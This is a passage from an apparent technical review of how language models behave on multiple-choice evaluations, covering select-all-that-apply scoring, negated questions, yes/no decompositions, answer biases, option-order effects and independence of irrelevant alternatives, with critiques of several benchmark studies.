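If more than one option can be right, the evaluator tells the model to select all that apply and compares its selections with the correct options. The table shows the usual scores for an example in which A, B, E and F are right and the model selects A, E and F.

| Score | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 if the two sets are identical, otherwise 0 | 0 |
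| Precision | Share of the selected options that are right | 3/3 = 1 |
| Recall | Share of the right options that the model selected | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Jaccard index | Options in both sets divided by options in either | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Count difference | Number selected minus number right | −1 |

Under exact match, a single misjudged option makes the whole answer wrong, so the score, like a set-level score, tends to fall as the list of options gets longer.

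In *SATA-BENCH*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested 27 models on 1,604 questions about news, laws, biomedical articles and other texts. They told the models in the prompt that each question had at least two correct options. The best model, o3, selected exactly the correct set of options on 41.8% of questions, with a precision of 87.5% and a recall of 81.2%. Most models selected too few options. Llama 3.1 70B selected 1.1 too few on average, which gave it a precision of 90% but an exact match on only 18% of questions.

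Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the average count difference. GPT-4.1's average difference was almost zero (−0.04), yet it selected the right number of options on only 46% of questions. An evaluator should therefore also report the average absolute difference, which was 0.85 for GPT-4.1.

To find out how much of the problem lies in deciding how many options to select, Xu, Cui and colleagues told three models how many options were right for each question. The models' average exact match rate rose from 33.0% to 54.0%, so not knowing this number matters a lot, but almost half of the answers were still wrong. Telling the models to consider each option separately lowered the rate to 30.5%.

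The instruction and scoring rule also affect how readily a model marks an option. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tested 31 models with six scoring schemes from education research, including one that rewards crossing out wrong options. LLaMA-3.1 tended not to cross options out. A model that selects too few options may therefore tend to leave options unmarked, whether a mark means "right" or "wrong". An evaluator can check this by asking for the wrong options as well as the right ones.

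### LogiHard's hardened items

LogiHard, described in *From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment* (Liu, Weng and colleagues, May 2026), combines compound options with multiple correct answers. Its questions come from civil-service tests, law-school admission tests and similar exams. Each "hardened" question originally had four options, one of them correct. These options become statements I to IV, and the model has to select every correct formula from a new list.

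| Formula | Example | Right when |
|---|---|---|
| Exactness | "only II" | II is the right statement |
| Disjunction | "II or IV" | II or IV is the right statement |
| Negation | "not IV" | IV is not the right statement |
| Compound negation | "not III and not IV" | the right statement is I or II |
| Universal distractor | "none of the above holds" | never |

In one item, either Zhang or Yan will win a position. If Zhang wins, an overseas project will suffer damage, and if Yan wins, the company will pause a domestic project. Only statement III follows from this. Of the new options, "not IV" and "not II" are therefore right, while "I or II", "only II" and "none of the above holds" are wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 selected exactly the two right options.

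The twelve models scored from 5.0% (Qwen3.6-plus) to 38.3% (GLM-5) on the hardened items, with GPT-5.4 at 31.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 26.7%. On items that kept their original options, the same models scored 52–74%. Thirty graduate-level volunteers scored 79.5% on the hardened items and 84.0% on the original versions.

Liu, Weng and colleagues draw broader conclusions than their design supports. They conclude that models judge the individual statements well but can't combine them reliably. They attribute this weakness to training on single-answer questions, which would teach a model to stop at the first right option, and they say the weakness is specific to machines.

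The models' original and hardened scores come from different questions, because the researchers put 1,461 questions in one pool and hardened the other 539. The volunteers answered the same questions in both forms, so their 4.5-point drop is a fairer measure of the effect of hardening, although seeing each question twice may have helped them.

The percentages are also hard to compare because the test was adaptive. A program chose each model's next item based on its earlier answers, while the volunteers all had the same 30 items. An adaptive test should give easier items to a model that is doing badly, which would raise its score. But this program also favored items rated as better at separating strong models from weak ones, and the researchers had given the highest ratings to items with compound negations. It may therefore have chosen many of the hardest formulas. Evaluators normally solve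 this problem by comparing ability estimates that account for each item's difficulty. But the researchers calculated difficulty from features of one model's reasoning about a question, not from how often models answered the hardened item correctly, so the ability estimates don't solve the problem here. Each model was also given at most about 60 hardened items, so GLM-5's 38.3% has a margin of error of at least 12 points.

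Lower odds of guessing correctly would also cause some of the drop, even if combining the statements were no harder for the models than judging them. A random guess on a five-option item with one right answer succeeds 20% of the time. If one or more of the five options may be right, there are 31 possible answers, so a random guess succeeds about 3% of the time.

### Disputed answers in the key

Liu, Weng and colleagues' method treats every statement other than the original answer as false, although they describe their answer key as valid by construction. In the item about Zhang and Yan, statement II is that Zhang won if the overseas project suffered damage. This doesn't follow from the premises, but it could be true, so "Not II" doesn't follow either. "Not II" is right only if it means "II is not the right answer to the original question".

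Another published item concerns a scholar who doubts that smoking and drinking shorten lives, because groups that avoid both die younger. The original task was to find the statement that most effectively challenges this argument, and the answer is II, that those groups also have monotonous, high-calorie diets. Statement III is that smoking and drinking are major causes of lung and liver cancer. Claude Opus 4.6 judged that III also challenges the argument, so it rejected the option "not III and not IV", which is correct according to the key. Opus's answer is consistent with its judgment of III, and the researchers describe that judgment as correct, yet they count the answer as a failure to combine statements. In the key, "not III" means only that III is not the best answer to the original question, whereas Opus took it to mean that III does not challenge the argument at all.

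To measure consistency without such disputes, an evaluator can ask the model about each statement separately, work out which formulas its answers make true, and compare these with the formulas it selects. A model can then misjudge a statement and still be consistent.

### How much of the loss comes from stopping early

Claude Opus 4.6 stopped early on at least one item. It wrote that "only I", "not III" and "not IV" were all true, but answered with "only I" alone, on the grounds that the question was which statement is definitely correct. The overall accuracy figures are consistent with this, at 31.2% on hardened items with one right option and 12.4% on items with several.

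But a model can't stop selecting too soon on an item with one right option, and 31.2% is only half the average for items with their original options (62.5%). Most of the loss must therefore have other causes, such as misjudged statements, disputed answer keys, selecting too many options or the lower chance of guessing right.

Across the twelve models, accuracy averaged about 25% on hardened items, 37 points lower than on items with their original options. By a rough calculation, stopping early accounts for at most about 6 to 11 of those points. If accuracy was 31.2% on hardened items with one right option and 12.4% on those with several, about a third of the responses must have been to items with several. Raising accuracy on those to 31.2% would add 6 points to the average. However, Liu, Weng and colleagues also report that 58.3% of responses stopped after one or two right options although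 the model had identified others in its reasoning. This is inconsistent with the estimate of one third, because it can only happen on items with several right options. Even if 58.3% of the items had several, raising accuracy on them to 31.2% would add only 11 points. These estimates are also uncertain because the 31.2% and 12.4% scores come from different questions.

People also tend to select too few options. In the SATA-BENCH study, non-experts selected 0.6 too few on average and matched the key exactly on 17.9% of questions, a lower rate than most of the larger models achieved. LogiHard's volunteers did far better on short logic puzzles with no time limit. The number of options people miss therefore depends on the material and their effort.

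Having several right answers does not always make a question harder for newer models. *EduArt* (2026), a benchmark of questions about art history, tested models including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. After allowing for language and images, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.7 times as high on check-all-that-apply items as on single-choice ones. In *HyperLogic* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese logic problems, seven models that could run code correctly answered 56–59% of questions with uncertain or multiple answers. These were among the easier question types, and accuracy on the hardest type was 15.3%. Neither benchmark uses compound options like LogiHard's, so LogiHard's low scores may reflect the formulas more than the need to find several answers. An evaluator could test this by giving models the same hardened items twice, once with the number of right options stated.

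## Testing negated questions and yes/no versions

An evaluator can negate the question as well as the options. In the simplest such test, the evaluator gives a model the same list of options twice, asking once which are correct and once which are incorrect. Every option is one or the other, so each should appear in exactly one of the two answers.

### Asking for the correct and the incorrect options

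Suppose a list has options A to D, and a model answers "A" when asked for the correct ones. Ahn and Yin (2025), in *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, score the pair of answers by removing the options that the model called incorrect and comparing the rest with the options it called correct. The comparison uses F1:

F1 = 2 × number of options in both sets / (size of one set + size of the other)

The inconsistency score is 1 − F1. If the model calls B and C incorrect, A and D remain. Only one of these matches the first answer, so F1 is 2/3 and the score is 0.33. The table shows other possible replies.

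| Options called incorrect | In both answers | In neither answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, D | none | none | 0 |
| B, C | none | D | 0.33 |
| B | none | C, D | 0.50 |
| no reply | none | B, C, D | 0.60 |
| A, B, C | A | D | 1 |

Only the last row contains a direct contradiction, because the model called A both correct and incorrect. In the three rows above it, the model left options out. An evaluator should therefore report the number of options in both answers separately from the number in neither.

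GPT-4 made both mistakes on one question, which asks for the greatest whole number *n* for which 101 × *n*² is at most 10,000. The options run from 7 to 11. GPT-4 correctly chose 9, but then listed 9, 10 and 11 as incorrect.

Ahn and Yin tested six models on three sets of questions: mathematics problems with up to five candidate answers generated by GPT-4, multiple-choice mathematics questions with five options, and questions about which of four equations belongs in a scientific paper. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average scores were 40 for GPT-4, 60 for Qwen2.5-72B, 69 for Mixtral-8x22B, 73 for Llama-3.3-70B, 75 for Falcon-40B and 80 for Llama-3-8B.

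Incomplete and missing answers also raise these scores, so the scores are not percentages of contradictory answers. On a five-option list, a model that always finds the right option but names only one incorrect option scores 60, and a model that doesn't reply to the second question scores 67. Ahn and Yin report that the open models often stopped without giving a valid answer, so these models' high scores may reflect failures to follow the instruction as well as conflicting judgments.

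The averages varied little over five runs of the same calls, with standard deviations below one point. Rewording the two questions usually changed them by a few points, although Mixtral's score on the multiple-choice mathematics questions rose from 64 to 73. Models whose answers varied more between repeated or reworded calls did not have higher inconsistency scores. For example, GPT-4's answers varied more than those of most open models. But Ahn and Yin attribute this to the open models' empty replies, which count as identical answers, so the comparison can't show whether variation and inconsistency are related. The inconsistency scores did correlate (0.67) with error rates on CondaQA, a test of negation in reading passages. With only six models, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in seven.

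Showing GPT-4 the worked solution behind each candidate answer lowered its score on the mathematics problems. Adding a sentence explaining that the incorrect options are those that differ from the correct ones also lowered the score, which suggests that GPT-4 had partly misunderstood the request. Scores also tended to be lower for shorter lists of options, but the formula makes this likely, since a model that names a single wrong option has answered completely when there are only two options.

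An uncertain model can also list the same option as both correct and incorrect, because a best guess with a probability below one half is probably incorrect. Asking for "the three incorrect options" prevents this overlap and discourages incomplete lists.

An earlier study, *It's Not Easy Being Wrong* (Balepur, Palta and Rudinger, 2023), avoided incomplete lists by using only two options. It tested models from that period on 500 questions from each of four datasets about common sense and science. After seeing ten worked examples, the models chose the correct option or, in a separate prompt, eliminated the incorrect one. GPT-3.5's two answers agreed on 72–87% of questions, depending on the dataset. When asked for the correct option twice, it gave the same answer on 97–98%, so random variation can't explain the difference. When it reasoned before answering, its choices and eliminations agreed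 on 76–86%.

All the models were less accurate at eliminating incorrect answers than at choosing correct ones. The smaller models often scored below the 50% expected from guessing, which would happen if they tended to overlook the word "incorrect". *Option-ID Based Elimination For Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) also found models poor at picking incorrect options, but warns that the prompt and the program that extracts the answer may be partly responsible.

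### When a negated question gets the same answer

Current models also fail on negated questions that have no list of answer options. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) made 105,048 pairs of questions from six benchmarks, two each on facts, logical reasoning and images. Each pair contains a question and its negated version, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". Any city except Madrid is a right answer to the second question. The negated versions use "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means".

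The researchers then took the questions each model had answered correctly without a negation and counted how often its answer changed when they added one. Averaged over the benchmarks, the rate ranged from 28.9% for Llama 3.1-8B to 62.6% for Gemma 3-27B. It was 48.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 60.3% for Claude Sonnet 5.

Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. This is surprising, because a model that is more confident in an answer should be better able to exclude it. Yoon and colleagues examined the internals of four open models and found that negation weakens the retrieval of the original answer and strengthens a favored alternative of the same kind, such as "Paris" for capitals. Because the model doesn't use the original answer to determine what to exclude, it repeats that answer if the weakening is too slight. In Gemma 3-12B, the attention of one component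 that helps retrieve the answer to words such as "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% when the answer changed, but only from 38% to 17% when it didn't.

The favored alternative can be the answer that the model should avoid, as "Paris" is for France. Yoon and colleagues identified each model's most frequent answer to negated questions of each type. When this answer matched the model's original answer, the model changed its answer less often in 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark. Gemma 3-12B changed its answer 34% of the time when the two matched and 53% of the time when they differed. The method may exaggerate this effect, because each time a model repeats an original answer, that answer becomes more likely to be the most frequent one.

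A changed answer shows that the negation had some effect, but not that the new answer is right. An automatic judge checked only whether the answer differed from the original and was of the right kind, such as a city, not whether it was true. Suppose someone is both a footballer and a coach. A model that completes "The occupation of this person is" with "footballer" and "The occupation of this person is not" with "coach" has changed its answer, but the second statement is false. So the share of correct answers to the negated questions may be lower than the share of changed answers.

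Giving the same answer to a question and its negation is a contradiction if the model interpreted the negated question literally. But people rarely ask "What is not the capital of Spain?", and a model might treat the "not" as a mistake. An evaluator could test this by asking for "a city that is not the capital of Spain", which makes it clear that the "not" is intentional.

Answering the ordinary question first can help a model answer the negated one. Rezaei and Reformat (2023), in *Negated Complementary Commonsense using Large Language Models*, had GPT-3 do this for questions about everyday situations. Combined with an explanation of the negation and a final check, this raised the share of answers that people judged acceptable from 78.7% to 89.8%. Reasoning about the ordinary question accounted for about 7 of the 11 percentage points.

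### One yes/no question for each option

An evaluator can also split an item into one yes/no question per option. If exactly one option is right, a model that chose A should answer "yes" for A and "no" for the others, at least when it is confident.

In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) applied this test to items that a model had answered correctly in every order of the options. They also replaced the correct option with "none of the above". The table gives results for MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, with no worked examples in the prompt.

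| Model | Accepts the right option | Rejects a wrong option | Picks "none of the above" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 93.3% | 43.7% | 18.3% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 97.2% | 41.7% | 22.6% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 90.7% | 58.8% | 24.7% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 87.6% | 68.5% | 23.7% |
| ChatGPT-4o-mini | 93.6% | 65.9% | 43.6% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 95.1% | 73.0% | 60.3% |

Even ChatGPT-4o accepted 27% of the wrong options. If its errors were independent, it would reject all three wrong options in 39% of four-option questions. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model may choose the option that seems least incorrect while also accepting others as correct.

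The "none of the above" result is evidence of incoherence even when the model's original answer was only a best guess. When "none of the above" replaces that answer, it has the same probability as the answer did, which was higher than that of any other option. A coherent model therefore has to choose it.

Some of the failures may occur because the models are unfamiliar with "none of the above" as an option. After the models saw examples in which it was the right answer, ChatGPT-3.5's rate rose from 24% to 49% and ChatGPT-4o's from 60% to 69%. But ChatGPT-4o did no better when the researchers replaced the right option with meaningless characters and allowed it to reply "no answer". It gave that reply for about 60% of the items.

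Wang and colleagues' other evidence is weaker. When models that had answered an item wrongly were allowed to select several options, they included the right one 79–94% of the time. A model that selected every option would score 100%, so this figure means little unless we know how many options the models selected.

The researchers also combined these question forms into a benchmark called MCQA+. Its score is the average accuracy over the forms, so it doesn't measure how often a model contradicts itself on the same item.

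More recent work finds a similar tendency not to reject a whole list. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Primitive Consistency in Jev*, gave three sizes of the decision model JevK5 questions that either could or could not be answered from a text. The models chose between two possible answers and "unable to answer", and separately judged, yes or no, whether the question was answerable. The two decisions conflicted in 37% of cases for the smallest model, 27% for the middle one and 17% for the largest. The middle model leaned towards "unanswerable" only in the yes/no version in 25% of cases, and only in the list in 4%. Some of this difference may be reasonable, because seeing a possible answer can help a model recognize that a question has one.

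Other decision models make the opposite mistake and reject right options. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, tested Jev, Liquid d1 and GPT-6 Luna Decisions on lists that could have several right options. One question was which of two tennis players is older, and two of the listed passages each gave one player's date of birth. All three models gave "yes" a probability below 0.5 when asked whether each of these passages supports the answer. These responses are partly defensible, since neither passage is enough to answer the question alone.

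Munot also compared the two formats by selecting every option whose probability reached a cutoff. With the best cutoff for each dataset, this method selected exactly the correct options in 34–64% of cases using the list probabilities and 24–54% using the yes/no probabilities. The yes/no format did better in only one of nine comparisons. It is therefore not a more reliable way to measure a model's beliefs about an option.

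Scoring yes/no questions also needs care, because guessing succeeds half the time. *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length, Problem Types* (2025) turns each item into one true and one false statement and requires a model to judge both correctly, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time, as on a four-option item. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), recent models averaged 94% on single-answer items and 87.5% on true/false items, even though true/false items are easier to guess. However, the two formats used different questions, with only 32 in each.

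### Wording that changes the question

A negated version is useful only if the negation changes nothing else about the question's meaning. Yoon and colleagues screened their questions with an automatic judge, which rejected 17% of them. Most of the rejected questions failed because the negation had also changed the meaning in another way, and 84% of those contained "never". For example, "Calcutta" is a correct answer to "What is not the capital of India?" but arguably a wrong one to "What is never the capital of India?", because it was the capital under British rule.

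Negating a question that already contains a negation creates a double negative. Asking for the incorrect answer to "What would Grace not do?" means asking for something Grace would do. Balepur and colleagues found that many of the explanations that argued for the wrong side were for such questions. An evaluator can screen out these questions beforehand. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026), which converts multiple-choice questions to other formats, excludes questions that ask which option is "incorrect", "false" or "NOT".

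A negative question is especially likely to sound leading when it uses a contraction. Someone who answers "yes" to "Isn't the guitar at the upper left?" usually means that the guitar is there.

A question can be reversed without using a negative word. Liu, Chen and colleagues asked the JevK5 models whether a response contained hallucinated (made-up) content, and separately whether it was factually correct. The probabilities of hallucination implied by the two answers still differed by an average of 0.19 for the smallest model, 0.14 for the middle one and 0.09 for the largest. The size of this gap predicted errors well. When a wrong decision was paired at random with a right one, the wrong one had the larger gap 91% of the time.

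Questions that ask for the *best* option cause a different problem, because several options may be acceptable. If an item asks for the most appropriate treatment, a model can accept two of the listed treatments as appropriate in separate yes/no questions without contradicting itself. Wang and colleagues took half of their material from medical exams, where such questions are common, so some of the "wrong" options that models accepted may have been true. An evaluator can remove these items with a filter like the one in *SuperGPQA* (2025), which flags "most" as well as "incorrect" in the final part of a question, or keep the comparison in the yes/no version by asking, "Is this the most appropriate of the four treatments?"

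### A bias towards yes or no

A model may accept a wrong option because of a mistake about the content or because it tends to answer "yes". Wang and colleagues' test doesn't distinguish between these causes. The direction of the bias varies between models. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models strongly favor "yes" and others "no", including current reasoning models. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), turning neutral A/B questions into yes/no questions increased the number of answers on the "no" side by 31–203% in English. All but one of the models also answered "no" more often when asked whether they disagreed, even though "no" then means agreement.

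A model can look good at rejecting wrong options just because it is biased towards "no", or at accepting right ones because it is biased towards "yes". The 2026 study therefore scores a model by the lower of its accuracies on questions whose answer is "yes" and questions whose answer is "no", so a model that always said "yes" would get 0. LLaMA 3 70B would get 41.7% by this rule on the MMLU items, compared with a mean of 69.5%.

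Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, measures a model's bias towards "yes" or "no" by asking a question and its reverse. If a model answers "yes" with probability 0.7 to both "Do you approve of this action?" and "Do you oppose it?", its probability of supporting the action is 0.7 on the first question and 0.3 on the second. The difference, 0.4, is its bias towards "yes". Its actual leaning is 0.7 + 0.3 − 1, or zero.

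A bias towards "yes" or "no" could come from the word itself or from its position in the prompt. Swapping the order of the two options reverses the effect of position but not the effect of the word. Huang tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on moral dilemmas. With reasoning turned off and "yes" listed first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a total bias of 0.91 towards "no". The word accounted for 0.70 of this and the position for 0.21.

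A third cause is a preference for giving an affirmative answer, whatever word expresses it. Huang measured this by replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. GPT-5.6 Luna, without reasoning, had almost no bias in the ordinary reversed test (0.08 towards "no"), but favored the label for the affirmative answer by 0.42. A test that only reverses the question and shuffles the answers would have missed this preference, possibly because a bias against the word "yes" canceled it out.

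The bias is largest where a model has no clear preference between the answers and disappears where it has a clear one, so these dilemmas may overstate the bias for factual questions that a model reliably answers correctly. More reasoning moved Sonnet 4.5's total bias 0.70 closer to zero, but reduced Luna's preference for affirming only from 0.42 to 0.22.

Huang also let the models state their decisions in their own words and had another model classify the replies. Two classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the replies and never assigned opposite decisions to the same reply. The classified decisions correlated closely with the models' ratings on numerical scales (median correlation 0.87). This method is a useful second check for an evaluator who suspects a yes/no bias, but it requires an extra model call for each answer.

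## Testing what happens when the list of options changes

An evaluator can also keep the question the same and change only the options. Reordering or relabeling them should not change the probability the model gives each answer. Adding or removing a wrong option should not change the relative odds of the others, as long as the edit gives no information about them. If the evaluator removes the correct option, the model should reject all the remaining ones if the format allows it.

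### Reordering and relabelling

According to *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found in 2024 that reordering the options changed language models' accuracy by 13 to 75 percentage points. Zheng and colleagues traced much of the effect to a preference for particular letters, such as A, regardless of which option they label. Changing the style of the labels had less effect. In *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) replaced the letters with numbers or Roman numerals, and the accuracy of five models changed by at most 1.7 points. That result doesn't rule out a preference for A, because a model might favor "1" or "I" in the same way.

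How often a model picks each letter depends on how often its answer changes when the options are reordered and how strongly it favors particular letters when that happens. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) separates these factors by asking each question once per rotation of its options, so that every option appears once under every letter. A model that always picks the same option then uses each letter equally often, so only questions on which the answer changes can make the letter counts uneven. The share of such questions is the *flip rate*. Suppose a model picks A in 31% of all its answers to four-option questions, 6 points above an even share of 25%. It might change its answer on 40% of questions and pick A in 40% of the answers to those (0.40 × 15 = 6), or change its answer on only 10% of questions but pick A in 85% of the answers to those (0.10 × 60 = 6). Across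 41 open models and 12 benchmarks, the flip rate was lower where accuracy was higher (rank correlation −0.95), and the changes were concentrated on questions where the model's two leading options had similar probabilities.

The effect of order is smaller in some current models but hasn't disappeared. In *Consider, Then Choose*, Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026) shuffled each question's options once and counted how many answers changed. The table gives their results for three commercial decision models and two open language models with a first-token readout. MMLU-Pro is a hard general-knowledge benchmark with ten options per question.

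| Model | Changed answers, average of five benchmarks | Changed answers, MMLU-Pro | Accuracy, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 5.3% | 7.7% | 81.8% |
| Mercury Decide | 9.8% | 22.3% | 63.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13.2% | 27.7% | 61.8% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 14.4% | 31.9% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.8% | 44.4% | 47.6% |

GPT-6 Luna gives identical answers to identical requests, so all of its changes come from the order.

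Shuffling the options changes more answers when the list is longer. On questions about bank customers' messages, it changed 4.7% of Qwen3-8B's answers with two options and 17.0% with twenty. Huang and colleagues also asked the model about each option alone, which gives a measure of certainty that can't depend on the order. Shuffling changed more than a third of the answers when the leading option had less than 80% of the probability by this measure, and 7% when it had at least 99.9%. The model's confidence on the multiple-choice question was little help in predicting which answers would change, since it averaged at least 93% in every group.

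Models that reason before answering seem to depend less on the order of the options. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the US law-school admission test, first with the options in their original order and then with them shuffled. After shuffling, answers switched between right and wrong on 0.5% of questions for GPT-5, 6.2% for QwQ-32B and 25–30% for two small models. Gains and losses nearly canceled, so no model's accuracy changed by a full percentage point. In five identical calls, the small models gave the same letter every time on 35–45% of questions, and GPT-5 did so on 93%. Ordinary variation between calls could therefore explain all of these changes.

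A flip rate also depends on how many orders the evaluator compares. Khan, Tiwari and R (2026) report in *Rigel-Ladon* that, with 12 options, Laya changed its answer on 8–12% of items between two random orders, but on 31% of items at least once over 24 orders. A low flip rate can also have a trivial explanation. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, Jev changed only 1% of its answers to questions about social bias, because it almost always declined to choose between the two groups of people.

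Reordering even the options to which a model gives very low probability can change its answer. Huang and colleagues kept Qwen3-8B's three leading options in place and shuffled the other 17. This changed 15.3% of the answers, slightly more than shuffling the three leading options among themselves (14.0%).

### Adding one option

*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* tests whether the presence of such options matters too. The researchers fixed their hypotheses, items and analysis code in advance, then made 299,463 calls to Jev. In each item, the model reads a short text and picks a label, such as the purpose of a message to a bank. The researchers used a preliminary run to find the strongest wrong label, B, to compare with the right label, A. They then asked Jev to choose between A and B, and again with a third option added. They measured shifts only on the 647 of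 2,500 items where both A and B had a probability of at least 0.05, so the shift sizes below apply to questions on which Jev was somewhat unsure.

Because identical calls to Jev vary, the odds of A against B would differ between the two lists even if the added option had no effect. The researchers therefore ran each list twice and calculated

squared shift = (*L*₃ − *L*₂)² − (*n*₃² + *n*₂²) / 2

*L*₂ and *L*₃ are the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) of A against B with two and three options. Each list is run twice, and *n*₂ and *n*₃ are the differences between the two runs. If *L*₂ is 1.00 in the first run and 0.90 in the second, and *L*₃ is 1.40 and then 1.20, the first runs differ by 0.40. The squared shift is then 0.40² − (0.10² + 0.20²) / 2 = 0.135. The result for a single item is unreliable and can even be negative, but the noise cancels in the average over many items. The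 typical shift is the square root of that average. Each *L* is averaged over lists with A before B and lists with B before A, which also cancels any preference for earlier options.

The table shows the typical shifts on the two main datasets, and how often the top choice changed across all the banking items.

| Added option | Typical shift in log-odds | Changed choices |
|---|---|---|
| A news topic unrelated to the text | 0.20–0.23 | 5.6% |
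| A random label from the same dataset | 0.20–0.21 | 5.8% |
| A label similar to A | 0.26–0.31 | 5.3% |
| A label similar to B | 0.24–0.32 | 5.4% |
| A paraphrase of B | 0.43–0.52 | 14.7% |
| None (identical calls) | – | 1.0% |

The news topics are the clearest evidence against IIA. They received at most 0.1% of the probability and are irrelevant to which banking label is right, yet they typically moved the log-odds by at least 0.20. A shift of 0.20 turns a probability of 0.70 into 0.66 or 0.74. The effect of similar labels is easier to defend, because a label similar to B moved the odds towards A by 0.10 on average, as it should if the two labels partly overlap in meaning and share B's probability.

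The paraphrase of B is a near-duplicate, like "feline" beside "cat", so it should take probability only from B. Jev came close to this: A's average probability fell only from 0.656 to 0.640, while B's fell from 0.344 to 0.236 and the paraphrase received 0.124. The choice changed 14.7% of the time, but some of these changes may therefore be harmless switches from B to its paraphrase.

Satisfying IIA perfectly would have been worse here. Kev-4B, an open decision model, scores each option separately, so adding options hardly changes the odds between A and B (0.01–0.03). But it also gave the paraphrase its own share of the probability, and the log-odds of A against the two wordings combined fell by 0.56, compared with 0.11 for Jev. Evaluators should therefore test IIA with clearly distinct options and score near-duplicates as a group.

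### Longer lists

The researchers also extended the list to as many as 255 options, adding either labels from unrelated datasets or mainly other labels from the same dataset.

| Options in the list | Shift, unrelated labels | Shift, same dataset | Accuracy, unrelated labels | Accuracy, same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 85.2% | 85.5% |
| 32 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 84.7% | 85.5% |
| 128 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 83.0% | 84.9% |
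| 255 | 1.02 | 0.80 | 81.4% | 83.9% |

The shift grows with the logarithm of the number of options. With unrelated labels, it rose by about 0.14 each time the number of options doubled, from 4 up to 128. A shift of 1 lowers a probability of 0.70 to 0.46 or raises it to 0.86, so a threshold that works for one list can fail for another even though accuracy has barely changed.

Other questions in the same call don't have this effect. When the researchers sent the choice between A and B together with up to 128 unrelated yes/no questions, A's average probability changed by less than 0.001. This agrees with the smaller test by Li and colleagues, who sent Jev ten related questions at once.

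### Scoring each option alone

An evaluator can remove the influence of the list by asking one yes/no question per option, because separate questions don't affect each other. The ratio between the "yes" probabilities of A and B then stayed almost fixed, with typical shifts of at most 0.02 in log-odds for lists of up to 128 options. But the option with the highest "yes" probability was right less often than Jev's answer to the choice question. Accuracy was 8.7 percentage points lower under the planned scoring, in which tied options share the credit. Even with full credit for every tie, the yes/no questions gave 78.5% accuracy, compared with 85.4% for the choice question. With 128 options, accuracy under the planned scoring was 69.3% for the yes/no questions and 84.9% for the choice question.

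Judging options one at a time gives scores that can be compared, but the model cannot weigh similar options against each other. Huang and colleagues combine both formats in a method called Runoff. It scores each option alone, keeps the top three or more, and then asks the model to choose among them, showing each option once in every position. On their two open models, scoring each option alone gave an average accuracy of 63.3%, and adding the comparison raised it to 69.0%. For GPT-6 Luna, Runoff removed all the changes caused by shuffling and raised accuracy from 75.4% to 77.0%. With Runoff, the answer does not depend on the order of the options, but it can still depend on which options are on the list.

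Ok and colleagues tested a simpler method that combines the probabilities from one order of the options and its reverse. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but the share of questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer in every rotation rose by 6.2 points.

### When the right option wins every pair but loses the list

In November 2026, Khan and colleagues repeated the IIA test on Laya, using the released version and one they had trained further. They built each longer question by adding options to a shorter one, so a 12-option question contained all the options in the smaller ones. The log-odds of the right option against a fixed wrong one rose each time the list doubled, in both versions and on all three sets of labels they report. Long lists of unrelated labels lowered Jev's odds, so the effect doesn't always go in the same direction. The sizes of the effects aren't comparable, because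 Khan and colleagues measured Laya's raw scores before the program rescaled them into probabilities.

They also asked Laya to choose between the right option and each wrong option separately. An option that is more probable than each of the others must also be the most probable on the full list. Yet in 22–38% of its errors on the full lists, Laya chose the right option in every pair. These answers are incoherent even if they are only best guesses.

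On questions with 24 options, the released version of Laya chose the right option from the full list in 67.6% of cases, and the right option won every pair in 65.4%. The two results agreed in 78% of cases, so the right option won every pair but lost the list in about 10% of cases, and won the list despite losing at least one pair in about 12%. An evaluator who compared only the two accuracy figures would see a difference of about two points and miss most of these contradictions. The order of the options may explain some of them, since Laya tended to be more accurate when the right option came early in the list. The evidence covers only one family of models and messages written by another language model.

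Survey questions with a rating scale are a poor test of IIA, because the meaning of each answer depends partly on the others. For example, an evaluator might remove "not at all important" from a scale that also offers "very important", "rather important" and "not very important". "Not very important" is then the lowest answer and may cover some of what the removed answer meant, so a model can reasonably give it a larger share than the original odds imply.

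### Removing the correct option

Removing the right answer changes how a model ranks the remaining options more than removing a wrong one does. Zhao and colleagues had models rank four options, then rank them again with one removed. On a scale from 0 to 100, the similarity between GPT-4o's two rankings was about 80 after they removed a wrong option and 66 after they removed the right one. Part of this gap is expected, because a model can easily keep the right option in first place if it is still on the list, whereas three wrong options may have no clear order.

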